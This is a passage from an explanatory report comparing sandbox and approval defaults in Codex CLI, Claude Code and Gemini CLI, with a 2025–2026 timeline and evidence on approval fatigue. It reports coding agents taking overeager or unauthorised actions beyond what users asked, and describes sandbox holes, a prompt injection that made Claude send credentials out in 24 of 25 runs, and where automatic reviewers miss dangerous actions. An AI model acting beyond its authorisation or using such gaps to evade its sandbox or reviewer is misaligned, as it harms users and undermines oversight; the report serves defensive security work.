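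OpenAI and Anthropic also offer cloud versions, which keep the agent off the developer's machine and limit its access to credentials. In Codex cloud, the setup script that installs dependencies can use secrets the user has configured, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and gives the session a more limited credential.

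### Sandboxes from other makers

Docker Sandboxes is a free product that runs an agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. *Let's protect Mini Me, part 2* (k33g, 2026) describes how it works. The microVM has its own files and its own copy of Docker, and the only host folder it can access is the working directory. Outgoing traffic goes through a proxy, which applies network rules and adds API keys to requests, so the keys never enter the microVM.

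This handles credentials better than putting them in a container. The private copy of Docker is also useful because it lets the agent build and run containers without access to the host's Docker socket. But k33g's claim that any damage stays inside the virtual machine is too strong, because the agent can change files in the working directory.

Docker has experimental support for Gemini CLI, which a developer starts with `sbx run gemini ~/my-project`. According to Docker's *Gemini* documentation, this command turns off Gemini CLI's approval prompts and built-in sandbox. It also doesn't load settings from `~/.gemini` on the host, so a developer can't rely on personal safety rules written there.

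Another approach leaves the agent on the host and sends its commands to a separate Linux system. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototypes that work with Claude Code, Codex and an agent called Pi. One runs Linux in an emulator inside Node.js, one uses Apple's container software, and one uses the virtual machine program QEMU.

In these prototypes, commands can access only the folders the user mounts and have no network access unless the user turns on a proxy. The agent's login stays outside the sandbox, which avoids the main weakness of a dev container. Willison also chose this design so that the agent can't modify itself. However, any hook or MCP server that still runs on the host isn't sandboxed, so the user has to make sure that the agent sends its work to the sandbox.

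There are many more tools of this kind. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares Docker Sandboxes with nono, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

### Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Anthropic's `srt` command confines a program and everything it starts, using the same macOS and Linux features as Claude Code's built-in sandbox. The program runs on the host with the tools already installed there, so it doesn't need a container image. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents `srt` as a way to sandbox any process, including other agents and MCP servers.

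On Linux, `srt` needs bubblewrap, `socat` and `ripgrep`, a file search program. Claude Code includes its own copy of `ripgrep`, but the standalone command doesn't. On macOS, it needs no extra packages. A developer installs it and starts Claude Code like this:

```bash
npm install -g @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime
srt claude
```

By default, `srt` blocks the network and almost all writing, so Claude Code won't work until the developer creates a settings file at `~/.srt-settings.json`. The file has to allow:

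- Writing to the project, `~/.claude`, `~/.claude.json` and the temporary directory. That directory is `/tmp` on Linux but `/private/tmp` on macOS, where `/tmp` is only a link to it.
- Connecting to `api.anthropic.com`, or to another provider that serves the model.
- Connecting to `claude.ai` and `platform.claude.com`, unless the developer uses an API key.

A developer who uses another provider should normally allow `api.anthropic.com` as well, because Claude Code contacts it to check a website before fetching its pages.

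Anthropic tells users to install `srt` outside any folder the sandboxed program can change. Otherwise, the program could replace `srt`, and the replacement would run without a sandbox the next time the developer used it.

Some files stay protected even in a writable project. At the project root, `srt` blocks changes to:

- `.git/hooks`
- `.git/config`, unless the user sets `allowGitConfig` to `true`
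- `.mcp.json`, which lists the project's MCP servers
- `.claude/commands` and `.claude/agents`
- shell startup files

This list doesn't include `.claude/settings.json`, which can define hooks. The required access to `~/.claude` also exposes the user's personal settings. Anthropic tells users to block other configuration files with `denyWrite`, which takes precedence over `allowWrite`. For unattended work, a developer should add both settings files to `denyWrite`.

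The built-in protection is stronger on macOS, which checks every write when it happens. On Linux, `srt` builds its list of protected files once, at launch. It reliably covers the project root, but it makes only a limited search of subfolders and misses anything that appears later. If the agent runs `git init` in a new subfolder, a later command can put a malicious hook there on Linux, while macOS blocks it. Linux users should therefore check for new repositories after an unattended session.

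On Linux, permission to write to a path also has no effect if the path doesn't exist yet, so on a new machine the developer has to create `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json` before starting Claude Code through `srt`.

What happens when there is a problem with the settings depends on the problem:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| `~/.srt-settings.json` doesn't exist, and the user hasn't passed another file | `srt` starts, blocks the network and allows writing only to a few folders such as `/tmp/claude` |
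| `~/.srt-settings.json` is empty, unreadable or invalid | `srt` refuses to start |
| The file passed with `--settings` is missing, empty, unreadable or invalid | `srt` refuses to start |

If a developer misspells the name of the default settings file, `srt` starts normally but without their rules. It then strictly limits network access and file writes, but doesn't apply any of the developer's rules that hide private files. Passing the file with `--settings` is safer because a misspelled name then causes an error.

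### Confining one MCP server with `srt`

Suppose Ana uses an MCP server that looks up bugs in her company's issue tracker. It needs to contact `issues.example.com` and save a cache, but it has no reason to read her SSH keys or change her project. She could save these settings as `/home/ana/srt/issues.json`:

```json
{
  "network": {
    "allowedDomains": ["issues.example.com"],
    "deniedDomains": []
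  },
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["~/.ssh", "~/.aws"],
    "allowWrite": ["~/.cache/issues"],
    "denyWrite": []
  }
}
```

The `network` and `filesystem` lines only group the rules. The others work as follows:

- `allowedDomains` lets the server connect to the issue tracker and nowhere else.
- `deniedDomains` is for exceptions to the allowed domains. It is empty because Ana has allowed only one host.
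- `denyRead` hides her SSH keys and Amazon credentials. The server can still read most other files.
- `allowWrite` lets the server save its cache. On Linux, Ana has to create this folder first.
- `denyWrite` is for protected files inside writable folders. The cache folder doesn't contain any.

She then changes the project's `.mcp.json` so that Claude Code starts the server through `srt`:

```json
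{
  "mcpServers": {
    "issues": {
      "command": "srt",
      "args": [
        "--settings", "/home/ana/srt/issues.json",
        "python3", "/home/ana/mcp/issues.py"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code communicates with this server through the server's standard input and output, which doesn't require network access. The server has to send its requests to the issue tracker through the proxy that `srt` provides, and those requests fail if it ignores proxy settings.

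Before relying on the settings, Ana can test them with two commands, both of which should fail:

```bash
srt --settings ~/srt/issues.json ls ~/.ssh
srt --settings ~/srt/issues.json curl https://example.com
```

Even inside the sandbox, a malicious server could read Ana's source code and post it to the issue tracker, where an attacker with an account might find it. To prevent that, she can add the project to `denyRead` and start the server from another directory.

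### The `codex sandbox` command

OpenAI's `codex sandbox` runs a command under the same limits that Codex applies to the model's commands. OpenAI presents it mainly as a way to test the sandbox, but it is also useful for running untrusted code.

For example, a developer may want to run the tests after Codex has edited a project. In their own terminal, `npm test` would run without the sandbox. On a Mac, they can keep the limits in place like this:

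```bash
codex sandbox macos --permissions-profile :workspace npm test
```

A custom profile, such as `npm-project`, works here too. Vaughan (2026) says in *Codex CLI codex sandbox Subcommand* that the developer can leave out the operating system's name and Codex will choose the right sandbox. One of Vaughan's examples uses `workspace-write` as the profile name, but that is the older sandbox mode. OpenAI calls the built-in profile `:workspace`.

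Other programs can run a command in the sandbox by passing it to `codex sandbox`. An agent's MCP configuration can also do this, as Ana's does with `srt`. Bolin also covers building other software on the sandbox.

Outside developers have started to reuse Codex's sandbox. Docs.rs' *codex-wrapper 0.1.2* documents a library that lets Rust programs call `codex sandbox` on macOS, Linux and Windows. A developer could use it to build a different agent without writing Seatbelt profiles or Windows permission rules. OpenAI also uses the sandbox, alongside automatic review and monitoring, in its own system for running persistent agents such as OpenClaw.

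`codex sandbox` is the better choice on native Windows, where `srt` support is still at an early stage. `srt` is easier for running Claude Code as a whole because Anthropic documents the files and hosts that Claude Code needs. With `codex sandbox`, the developer would have to write and test a profile for Claude Code.

### Has Google released anything comparable?

Google doesn't appear to have released a standalone version of Gemini CLI's sandbox. Google's guide explains how to run Gemini CLI in a sandbox but gives no command for running another program that way. Asking the agent to run the program isn't a good substitute because it involves a model and, with the older sandbox, puts the program in the same container as Gemini CLI's credentials.

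Google's closest equivalent is gVisor, which it developed and released as open source. Developers can use gVisor with any Docker container, and Willison notes that Anthropic uses it for Claude.ai. But gVisor is a general tool for isolating containers, with no settings for a coding agent's protected files. The developer still has to decide what to mount and which hosts to allow.

Because Gemini CLI is open source, a Mac user could also apply one of its Seatbelt profiles to another program with `sandbox-exec`. They would have to fill in the folder paths that Gemini CLI normally supplies and recheck the profile after each update. For most people, `srt` or `codex sandbox` would be less work.

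### Licences and maturity

Both released commands have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use and modify the code, including in commercial products. The licence covers the whole Codex CLI, according to Brethof AI's *Codex review*. Claude Code is closed source, but its built-in sandbox uses the same package as `srt`, so outsiders can inspect the code that enforces the sandbox's limits.

`srt` is still changing quickly. Anthropic released it as open source on 20 October 2025 (Song, *Sandbox Runtime*). By June 2026, it had reached version 0.0.56, with about 170,000 downloads a week and 52 published versions (DepScope, *@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime*), an average of more than one new version a week. Anthropic calls it a beta research preview and warns that the settings format may change.

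An early bug in `srt` shows why users should test it. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, `srt` failed to enforce its network limits when its settings allowed no domains. A user who wanted no network access could therefore have had less protection than someone who allowed one site. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

In May 2026, Willison judged `srt` mature enough to try properly. That is fair for a developer who can check the settings and tolerate occasional changes. A company that builds a product on `srt` should pin the version it uses and run tests like Ana's before each upgrade.

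`codex sandbox` is part of a widely used agent. A fault in the sandbox also affects Codex itself, so OpenAI has a strong reason to fix it. But the command-line options can change with any Codex release, so programs that depend on `codex sandbox` need the same precautions.

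## How did the defaults change between 2025 and 2026?

Codex CLI is the only one of the three agents whose sandbox became the default on new platforms. The sandbox was on by default for Mac users at launch in April 2025, reached Linux by that August, and left its experimental stage on Windows in February 2026. Anthropic and Google also built sandbox features but left them off by default.

Three kinds of change are easy to confuse. Changing a default alters how the tool behaves for people who never open the settings. A new option affects only the people who choose it. Replacing a primitive changes what enforces the limits, ideally without changing the limits themselves. Most of the Codex dates below are when OpenAI changed its code or documentation, and users got each change in a later release.

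### Codex at launch

Codex initially asked before doing almost anything. In the README from the launch, OpenAI described three approval modes:

- Suggest, the default, let Codex read files in the project but required approval for every edit and every command.
- Auto Edit let it change files without asking, but not run commands.
- Full Auto let it do both without asking. Commands had no network access and could write only to the working directory and temporary files.

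Codex also warned users who started Auto Edit or Full Auto in a folder that Git didn't track, because they might not be able to undo its changes.

According to OpenAI's description, Codex ran in a Seatbelt sandbox on macOS. On Linux, OpenAI recommended Docker and supplied a script that started Codex in a container, with a firewall that blocked everything except OpenAI's API. Linux users who didn't use a container apparently had no sandbox, although OpenAI told users that Codex "always runs in a sandbox first". The same applied to Windows users, because they had to run Codex in WSL2.

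The Mac sandbox let commands write to `~/.codex`, where Codex kept its settings and the user's personal instructions for the model. A malicious command could have added an instruction there for the model to follow in every later session. By August 2025, OpenAI described the workspace as including only the current directory and temporary directories.

### Codex stops asking about every command

The largest change to Codex's defaults came between April and August 2025, when Auto replaced Suggest. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), by 27 August Codex could edit files and run commands in the working directory without asking, but still needed approval to work elsewhere or use the network. In April, a developer who asked Codex to run the tests had to approve `npm test`, but by late August the command normally ran without a prompt.

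This made the sandbox much more important. Under Suggest, a user who read each prompt could stop a bad command before it started. Auto runs routine commands without asking first, so the sandbox has to contain any damage they do.

In August, Codex recommended Auto for folders under version control and read-only mode for others. Version control helps a developer undo a bad edit, but it doesn't indicate whether the project came from a stranger. OpenAI soon added a trust check. The October version of OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) describes Codex as read-only until the user marks the workspace as trusted, after which it switches to Auto. The June 2026 documentation includes both the version control check and the trust check.

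OpenAI also changed the `--full-auto` option. In August, it selected the `on-failure` approval policy, under which Codex tried a command in the sandbox and asked the user for approval if the command failed. By October, it selected `on-request`, which lets the model ask before trying a command that it expects the sandbox to block.

### A built-in sandbox on Linux

OpenAI wrote the first Codex CLI in TypeScript, so users had to install Node.js. It announced a move to Rust around 1 June 2025, the date of the discussion thread *Codex CLI is going native* (2025). According to heise online's *Security and performance*, the maintainers' first reason was to remove the need for Node, which frustrated some users and prevented others from running Codex.

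Sandboxing was another reason. OpenAI explained in *codex-rs*, an early README for the Rust version, that a Rust program could call Landlock and seccomp directly. The Rust version still lacked many features, so OpenAI told users to keep using the TypeScript version for the time being.

By 27 August, OpenAI had documented Landlock and seccomp as the normal sandbox on Linux. Linux users no longer needed Docker to get a sandbox, so both the default and the mechanism behind it changed for them. OpenAI's *Codex CLI (Rust Implementation)* shows that by 30 October npm installed the Rust version.

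### From Landlock to bubblewrap

On 4 February 2026, OpenAI added bubblewrap to Codex as an opt-in experiment. OpenAI's *linux-sandbox* (2026) explains that bubblewrap was added because it could keep some directories read-only inside a writable workspace and offered finer control over the network. On 11 March, OpenAI made bubblewrap the default and removed the experimental setting.

The change reached users in version 0.115.0, and some of them found that their commands no longer ran. Within a week of changing the default, OpenAI had fixed three problems:

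- On some Ubuntu machines, the system's security policy blocked the bundled copy of bubblewrap.
- If a developer opened a project through a symbolic link, commands could start in a directory that didn't exist inside the sandbox.
- If the settings listed a writable folder that was missing, the sandbox wouldn't start. This affected people who shared one settings file between Windows and WSL, where the same folders don't always exist.

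Version 0.115 also ended support for WSL1, which had lasted through version 0.114.

Some documentation lagged behind the code. On 30 March, a guide hosted by Mintlify still called bubblewrap experimental and told readers to enable it with a setting OpenAI had removed almost three weeks earlier. By June, OpenAI was telling Linux users to install bubblewrap before using the sandbox.

OpenAI also changed how its sandbox handles protected paths that don't exist yet. In March, it described the sandbox as stopping commands from creating them. By April, it had made an exception for a missing `.git`.

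### Windows

OpenAI added Codex's first Windows sandbox on 30 October 2025 as an experimental feature, off by default. On 18 November, Codex stopped suggesting that Windows users install WSL and began prompting them to turn on the new sandbox when they chose Auto, according to OpenAI's code history.

The early version had several holes, which OpenAI closed over the following months:

- It stored the identifiers that the sandbox relied on in the project's `.codex` directory, where a sandboxed command could change them. OpenAI moved the file on 17 November.
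- Any folder that the Everyone group could write to was open to sandboxed commands. On 20 November, OpenAI began adding explicit denials to such folders, which reduced the problem but didn't end it.
- Commands could write to `.git` until 24 November, although the Mac sandbox already prevented this.
- All workspaces shared one identifier. If a developer had used Codex in two projects, a command in one could write to the other. OpenAI gave each workspace its own identifier on 3 February 2026.

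OpenAI built the elevated version in December to block network access more reliably, and on 8 January 2026 Codex began prompting users to set it up.

The default changed on 11 February, when OpenAI moved the sandbox out of its experimental settings. The setup screen no longer let users continue in read-only mode, so they had to choose one of the two sandboxes or quit. The same change required users to trust a new folder or quit. OpenAI's general documentation from June still describes starting in read-only mode, so this stricter rule may apply only on Windows.

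Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex on Windows* that the Codex desktop app came to Windows on 4 March with the same kind of sandbox. On 13 March, OpenAI made the private desktop the default for sandboxed commands. If Codex can't create the private desktop, it doesn't switch to the shared one unless the user turns the feature off.

Wiesen's article explaining the design appeared on 13 May (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*), three months after the Windows sandbox left its experimental stage.

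Microsoft announced MXC on 2 June, and Codex users could select it from 17 September. A day later, OpenAI turned on the network setting `allow_local_binding` by default for MXC users only, because MXC can't enforce the stricter value, according to Navigara. The default remains off elsewhere. The same settings file can therefore give commands different access to local servers on two machines.

### Permission profiles

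Until early 2026, Codex's sandbox policy couldn't limit which files commands could read. On 11 February, OpenAI added support for such limits but kept broad read access as the default. Codex couldn't yet enforce the limits on Linux or Windows, so it refused to run a command there if the policy included them. Running the command anyway would have let it read everything while the user thought their files were hidden.

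The first version of the `[permissions]` settings was in the code by 9 March. That day, OpenAI fixed a conflict with the older settings. If a project was writable and the older settings also listed its `docs` folder as readable, the new code could treat `docs` as read-only, and commands on a Mac could no longer change it. After the fix, the older settings kept their original meaning.

The format kept changing during the beta. In June, OpenAI told users to hide a file by setting its entry to `"none"`, but in July it listed `"deny"` instead. Anyone who wrote a profile before July should check that it still hides the files listed in it. OpenAI advises companies that restrict profiles to keep the older restriction on sandbox modes until every developer has version 0.138.0 or later.

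### Claude Code changes who approves

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, two months before Codex CLI. It could read files without asking but prompted the user before editing files, running most shell commands or using the network. It had no built-in sandbox.

In October 2025, Anthropic added the optional sandbox and released its runtime as open source. The sandbox was off by default both then and in November 2026, and there is no sign that Anthropic turned it on by default in between.

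In March 2026, Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code as an option for people who wanted fewer approval prompts without skipping permission checks altogether. Version 2.1.283 made it the default for most interactive sessions, so a classifier began making approval decisions that new users had made themselves in 2025.

The sandbox's effect on approvals also changed. Anthropic introduced the sandbox to reduce prompts, and before version 2.1.324, turning it on normally let sandboxed commands run without approval prompts. Someone who turned it on in 2025 for that reason may find that approvals work differently after an update, even though their file and network limits are the same.

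### Gemini CLI adds options and loses two profiles

Google launched Gemini CLI in June 2025 with optional sandboxing. According to Google's *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI* as of September 2025, users could request Seatbelt on a Mac, or a Docker or Podman container on any system. They had to build the container image themselves or get one from their organisation. By August 2026, Google supplied a default image, which removed a step that had probably put some people off.

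By then Google had also added gVisor, LXC, the native Windows sandbox, tool sandboxing and sandbox expansion, none of which changed the defaults for new users. Google's guide doesn't date these additions, but Agent Safehouse found only Seatbelt, Docker and Podman in the February code, so the new sandboxing methods probably arrived between February and August 2026.

The Mac profiles changed more than the default did:

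| Profile | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| `permissive-open` (default) | Yes | Yes |
| `permissive-proxied` | Yes | Yes |
| `restrictive-open` | Yes | Yes |
| `permissive-closed` | Yes | No |
| `restrictive-closed` | Yes | No |
| `restrictive-proxied` | No | Yes |
| `strict-open` | No | Yes |
| `strict-proxied` | No | Yes |

Both profiles without network access were still in the code in February 2026, but Google's documentation no longer included them by August. A developer whose startup file still selects `permissive-closed` should switch to a `proxied` profile and supply a proxy that allows only the necessary hosts.

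Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile, `permissive-open`, may have become stricter under the same name, or Google may have just described the same rules more precisely. In September 2025, Google described the profile as restricting writes outside the project but allowing most other operations. In August 2026, it described the profile as denying operations by default, with exceptions for broad reading, network access and writing to the project. Such a change would matter because a profile that starts by allowing everything also allows any operation its author forgot to block.

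Gemini CLI's sandbox setting also moved. In 2025, users put `"sandbox": "docker"` at the top level of the settings file, but the newer documentation puts it inside `tools`. Anyone with an old settings file can check the footer of the Gemini CLI window to see whether the sandbox still starts.

### Antigravity CLI

Google moved individual accounts from Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI on 18 June 2026, so Gemini CLI's defaults now affect only organisations with a licence and people with a paid API key.

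It is unclear whether Antigravity CLI has its sandbox on by default. It is a separate product, so it may not share Gemini CLI's defaults or apply users' old sandbox settings. Users can check whether the sandbox is on by asking the agent to create a file in the home directory, which is also the test for Gemini CLI's tool sandboxing.

### Timeline

"By" marks the earliest date on which documentation or code shows a change that may have happened earlier.

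| Date | Tool | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Research preview with approval prompts and no built-in sandbox | Launch |
| April 2025 | Codex CLI | Suggest mode by default; Seatbelt on macOS, Docker recommended on Linux | Launch |
| June 2025 | Gemini CLI | Sandbox available but off | Launch |
| By 27 August 2025 | Codex CLI | Auto replaces Suggest | Default switched |
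| By 27 August 2025 | Codex CLI | Landlock and seccomp provide a built-in Linux sandbox | Primitive replaced, default switched |
| By 19 October 2025 | Codex CLI | Read-only until the user trusts the folder | Default switched |
| October 2025 | Claude Code | Built-in sandbox and open-source runtime | Option added |
| 30 October 2025 | Codex CLI | Experimental Windows sandbox | Option added |
| 4 February 2026 | Codex CLI | Experimental bubblewrap support | Option added |
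| 11 February 2026 | Codex CLI | Windows sandbox leaves its experimental stage | Default switched |
| By 9 March 2026 | Codex CLI | First version of the `[permissions]` settings | Option added |
| 11 March 2026 | Codex CLI | Bubblewrap replaces Landlock for file limits | Primitive replaced |
| March 2026 | Claude Code | Auto mode | Option added |
| 18 June 2026 | Gemini CLI | Individual accounts move to Antigravity CLI | Access changed |
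| By August 2026 | Gemini CLI | gVisor, LXC, native Windows and tool sandboxing | Options added |
| By August 2026 | Gemini CLI | Mac profiles without network access leave the documentation | Options removed |
| 17 September 2026 | Codex CLI | Users can select MXC on Windows | Option added |
| By November 2026 | Claude Code | Most interactive sessions start in auto mode (2.1.283) | Default switched |
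| By November 2026 | Claude Code | Sandboxed commands go through normal permission checks (2.1.324) | Default switched |

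## What is known about the effects of these defaults?

No published study appears to compare the harm coding agents do with a sandbox on by default and with it off. Most available figures come from Anthropic and concern approval prompts, which were Claude Code's main protection until auto mode began to replace them as the default in August 2026. OpenAI has published some figures from its own use of Codex. There seem to be none for Gemini CLI.

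### How carefully people read approval prompts

Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, according to usage data from Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%, without explaining the difference. Neither figure measures how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands such as `npm test`, so a developer who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

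Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. But users also reject plans because they want a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure attention alone.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the drop may also arise because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

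The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in an environment set up for the study. Because none of their own files were at risk, they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a share the researchers consider an underestimate.

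Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, most of them Claude Code users. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% do, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

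Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

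### Fewer prompts and less harm

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but it doesn't say in its containment article whose sessions it compared or over what period. The figure also predates version 2.1.324. Since that version, turning on the sandbox no longer removes prompts by itself.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a reviewing agent decided them instead, approving 713 and rejecting 7. Codex found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

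OpenAI calls this snapshot illustrative and says its ratios depend on the work and the configuration. The ratios can't be compared with Anthropic's 84% because OpenAI counted all actions, whereas Anthropic counted only prompts.

Neither company's figure shows that users came to less harm. In a controlled study outside software development, fewer prompts were associated with weaker protection. In that study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

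One group approved or refused every action and saw 18 prompts. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for actions such as spending money or deleting something, and saw 10.9 prompts on average. The share of unwanted actions the second group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Most of its rules were "ask", and people approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

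Yan didn't test a sandbox, which can stop an action even after someone approves it. A sandbox may also change how people respond to the prompts that remain. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in one. Being less cautious makes sense for actions inside the sandbox, but in Codex many of the remaining prompts are requests to act outside it, where it no longer protects the user.

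### How well automatic review works

Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. The figure comes from 52 real cases from its employees' sessions, of which auto mode missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

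Other tests have produced very different results:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks (*Measuring the Permission Gate*) | 142 | 81% |

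Anthropic ran or commissioned all but the last of these studies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* is the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode. It used 128 tasks, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs, in which the user's goal was clear but the request did not specify exactly what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper.

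Part of the reason is that auto mode allows file edits inside the project without sending them to the classifier, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control. But the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it. The 81% figure is therefore a fair warning about vague requests, but not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, where many requests are clearer.

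Anthropic found a similar weakness in most of the misses it examined, where the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the branch's history. The classifier also doesn't see the output of commands, which protects it from injected instructions but hides facts it may need, such as which jobs belong to the user.

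*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that Codex's reviewer can see shortened command output and run its own read-only checks. The paper's main finding is that such reviewers do better when they are told explicitly what the user authorised. Developers can apply this by naming the branches or files they mean.

In OpenAI's tests, the Codex reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that came from certain prompt injections, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The second figure drops to 90.2% when other categories, such as destructive deletions, are included. The two companies used different test cases, so these rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better than Claude Code's.

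One evaluation did put both products through the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each:

| Product and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode can explain little of Claude Code's result, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex rows show more about the effect of settings, because the model was the same in both. Full access removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, so the test can't separate their effects. But Trajectory Labs also used its own browser tools, which ran through an MCP server outside Codex's sandbox, so the reviewer probably accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI has since released a new version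 of the reviewer.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is the closest published measure of harm under the two approval methods. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

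### When the user is deceived

Anthropic took the prompt that deceived an employee in its February 2026 exercise and ran it 25 times. Claude sent the credentials to an outside server in 24 of those runs. This measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often such attacks happen or how many employees they would deceive.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would have worked, because the instructions came from the user. It doesn't report repeating the exercise with those limits, but the reasoning is sound because a command can't send a file it can't read, and it can't use a connection that the system blocks.

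A sandbox's protection depends on what it restricts. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox doesn't by itself hide credential files, and a user may be deceived into approving a harmful network connection. Anthropic also acknowledges that the code it wrote around standard isolation features has had flaws.

### How many people change the defaults

Anthropic hasn't published the share of Claude Code users who turn on the sandbox, and OpenAI hasn't published the share of Codex users who choose full access. Trębacz and colleagues say that frustration with approvals leads users to switch to full access, but don't say how many do. OpenAI's internal data would be a poor guide to what other users choose, because OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex in the sandbox.

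According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Some of these sessions may have run inside a container, as Anthropic recommends, so the share with no protection may be lower.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as any command that starts with `python`. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. Trębacz and colleagues found the same `python` rule among "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's own Codex users. In Codex, such a rule lets the command run outside the sandbox, so it weakens a default that the user may think still protects them.

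The security company UpGuard (2026) examined more than 18,000 public Claude Code permission files on GitHub and reported that one in five developers let the agent take high-risk actions without human oversight. Developers who publish these files may be less careful than others, so the share among all users could be lower.

Claude Code users also rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting an agent can prevent further damage, but it can't take back a file the agent has already uploaded.

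Growing trust is only one possible explanation for the increase. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind these figures, Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people gradually changing a setting they never wanted. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

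Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of a wider group, found more caution, with 63% of technologists saying they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's data, which counts sessions, because a few heavy users can account for many of them.

Some developers write security rules in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and estimated that about 4–16% of the security rules in them had a matching control in Claude Code. A permission rule can block a particular command, for example, but no built-in control can enforce "never commit secrets", because that requires checking the contents of each commit. Claude Code doesn't show developers which of their rules it can enforce.

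## What do the differences show about each company's threat model and priorities?

A default is weak evidence of what a company fears, because convenience and compatibility also shape it. The evidence is stronger if the default matches a reason the company has given, or if the company kept it despite a real drawback. OpenAI's decision to block network access by default meets both conditions. Anthropic and Google leave their sandboxes off by default, which doesn't fit what either company has written about sandboxing.

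### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI presents the sandbox mainly as a way to let Codex work alone. In its sandbox guide, OpenAI tells users they are trusting enforced limits and not just "the agent's intentions". Wiesen writes that the point of using Codex is for agents to work without the user's "constant attention". Windows users once had to choose between approving nearly everything and allowing everything, which Wiesen calls "subpar". Bolin describes the boundaries as "limits you control".

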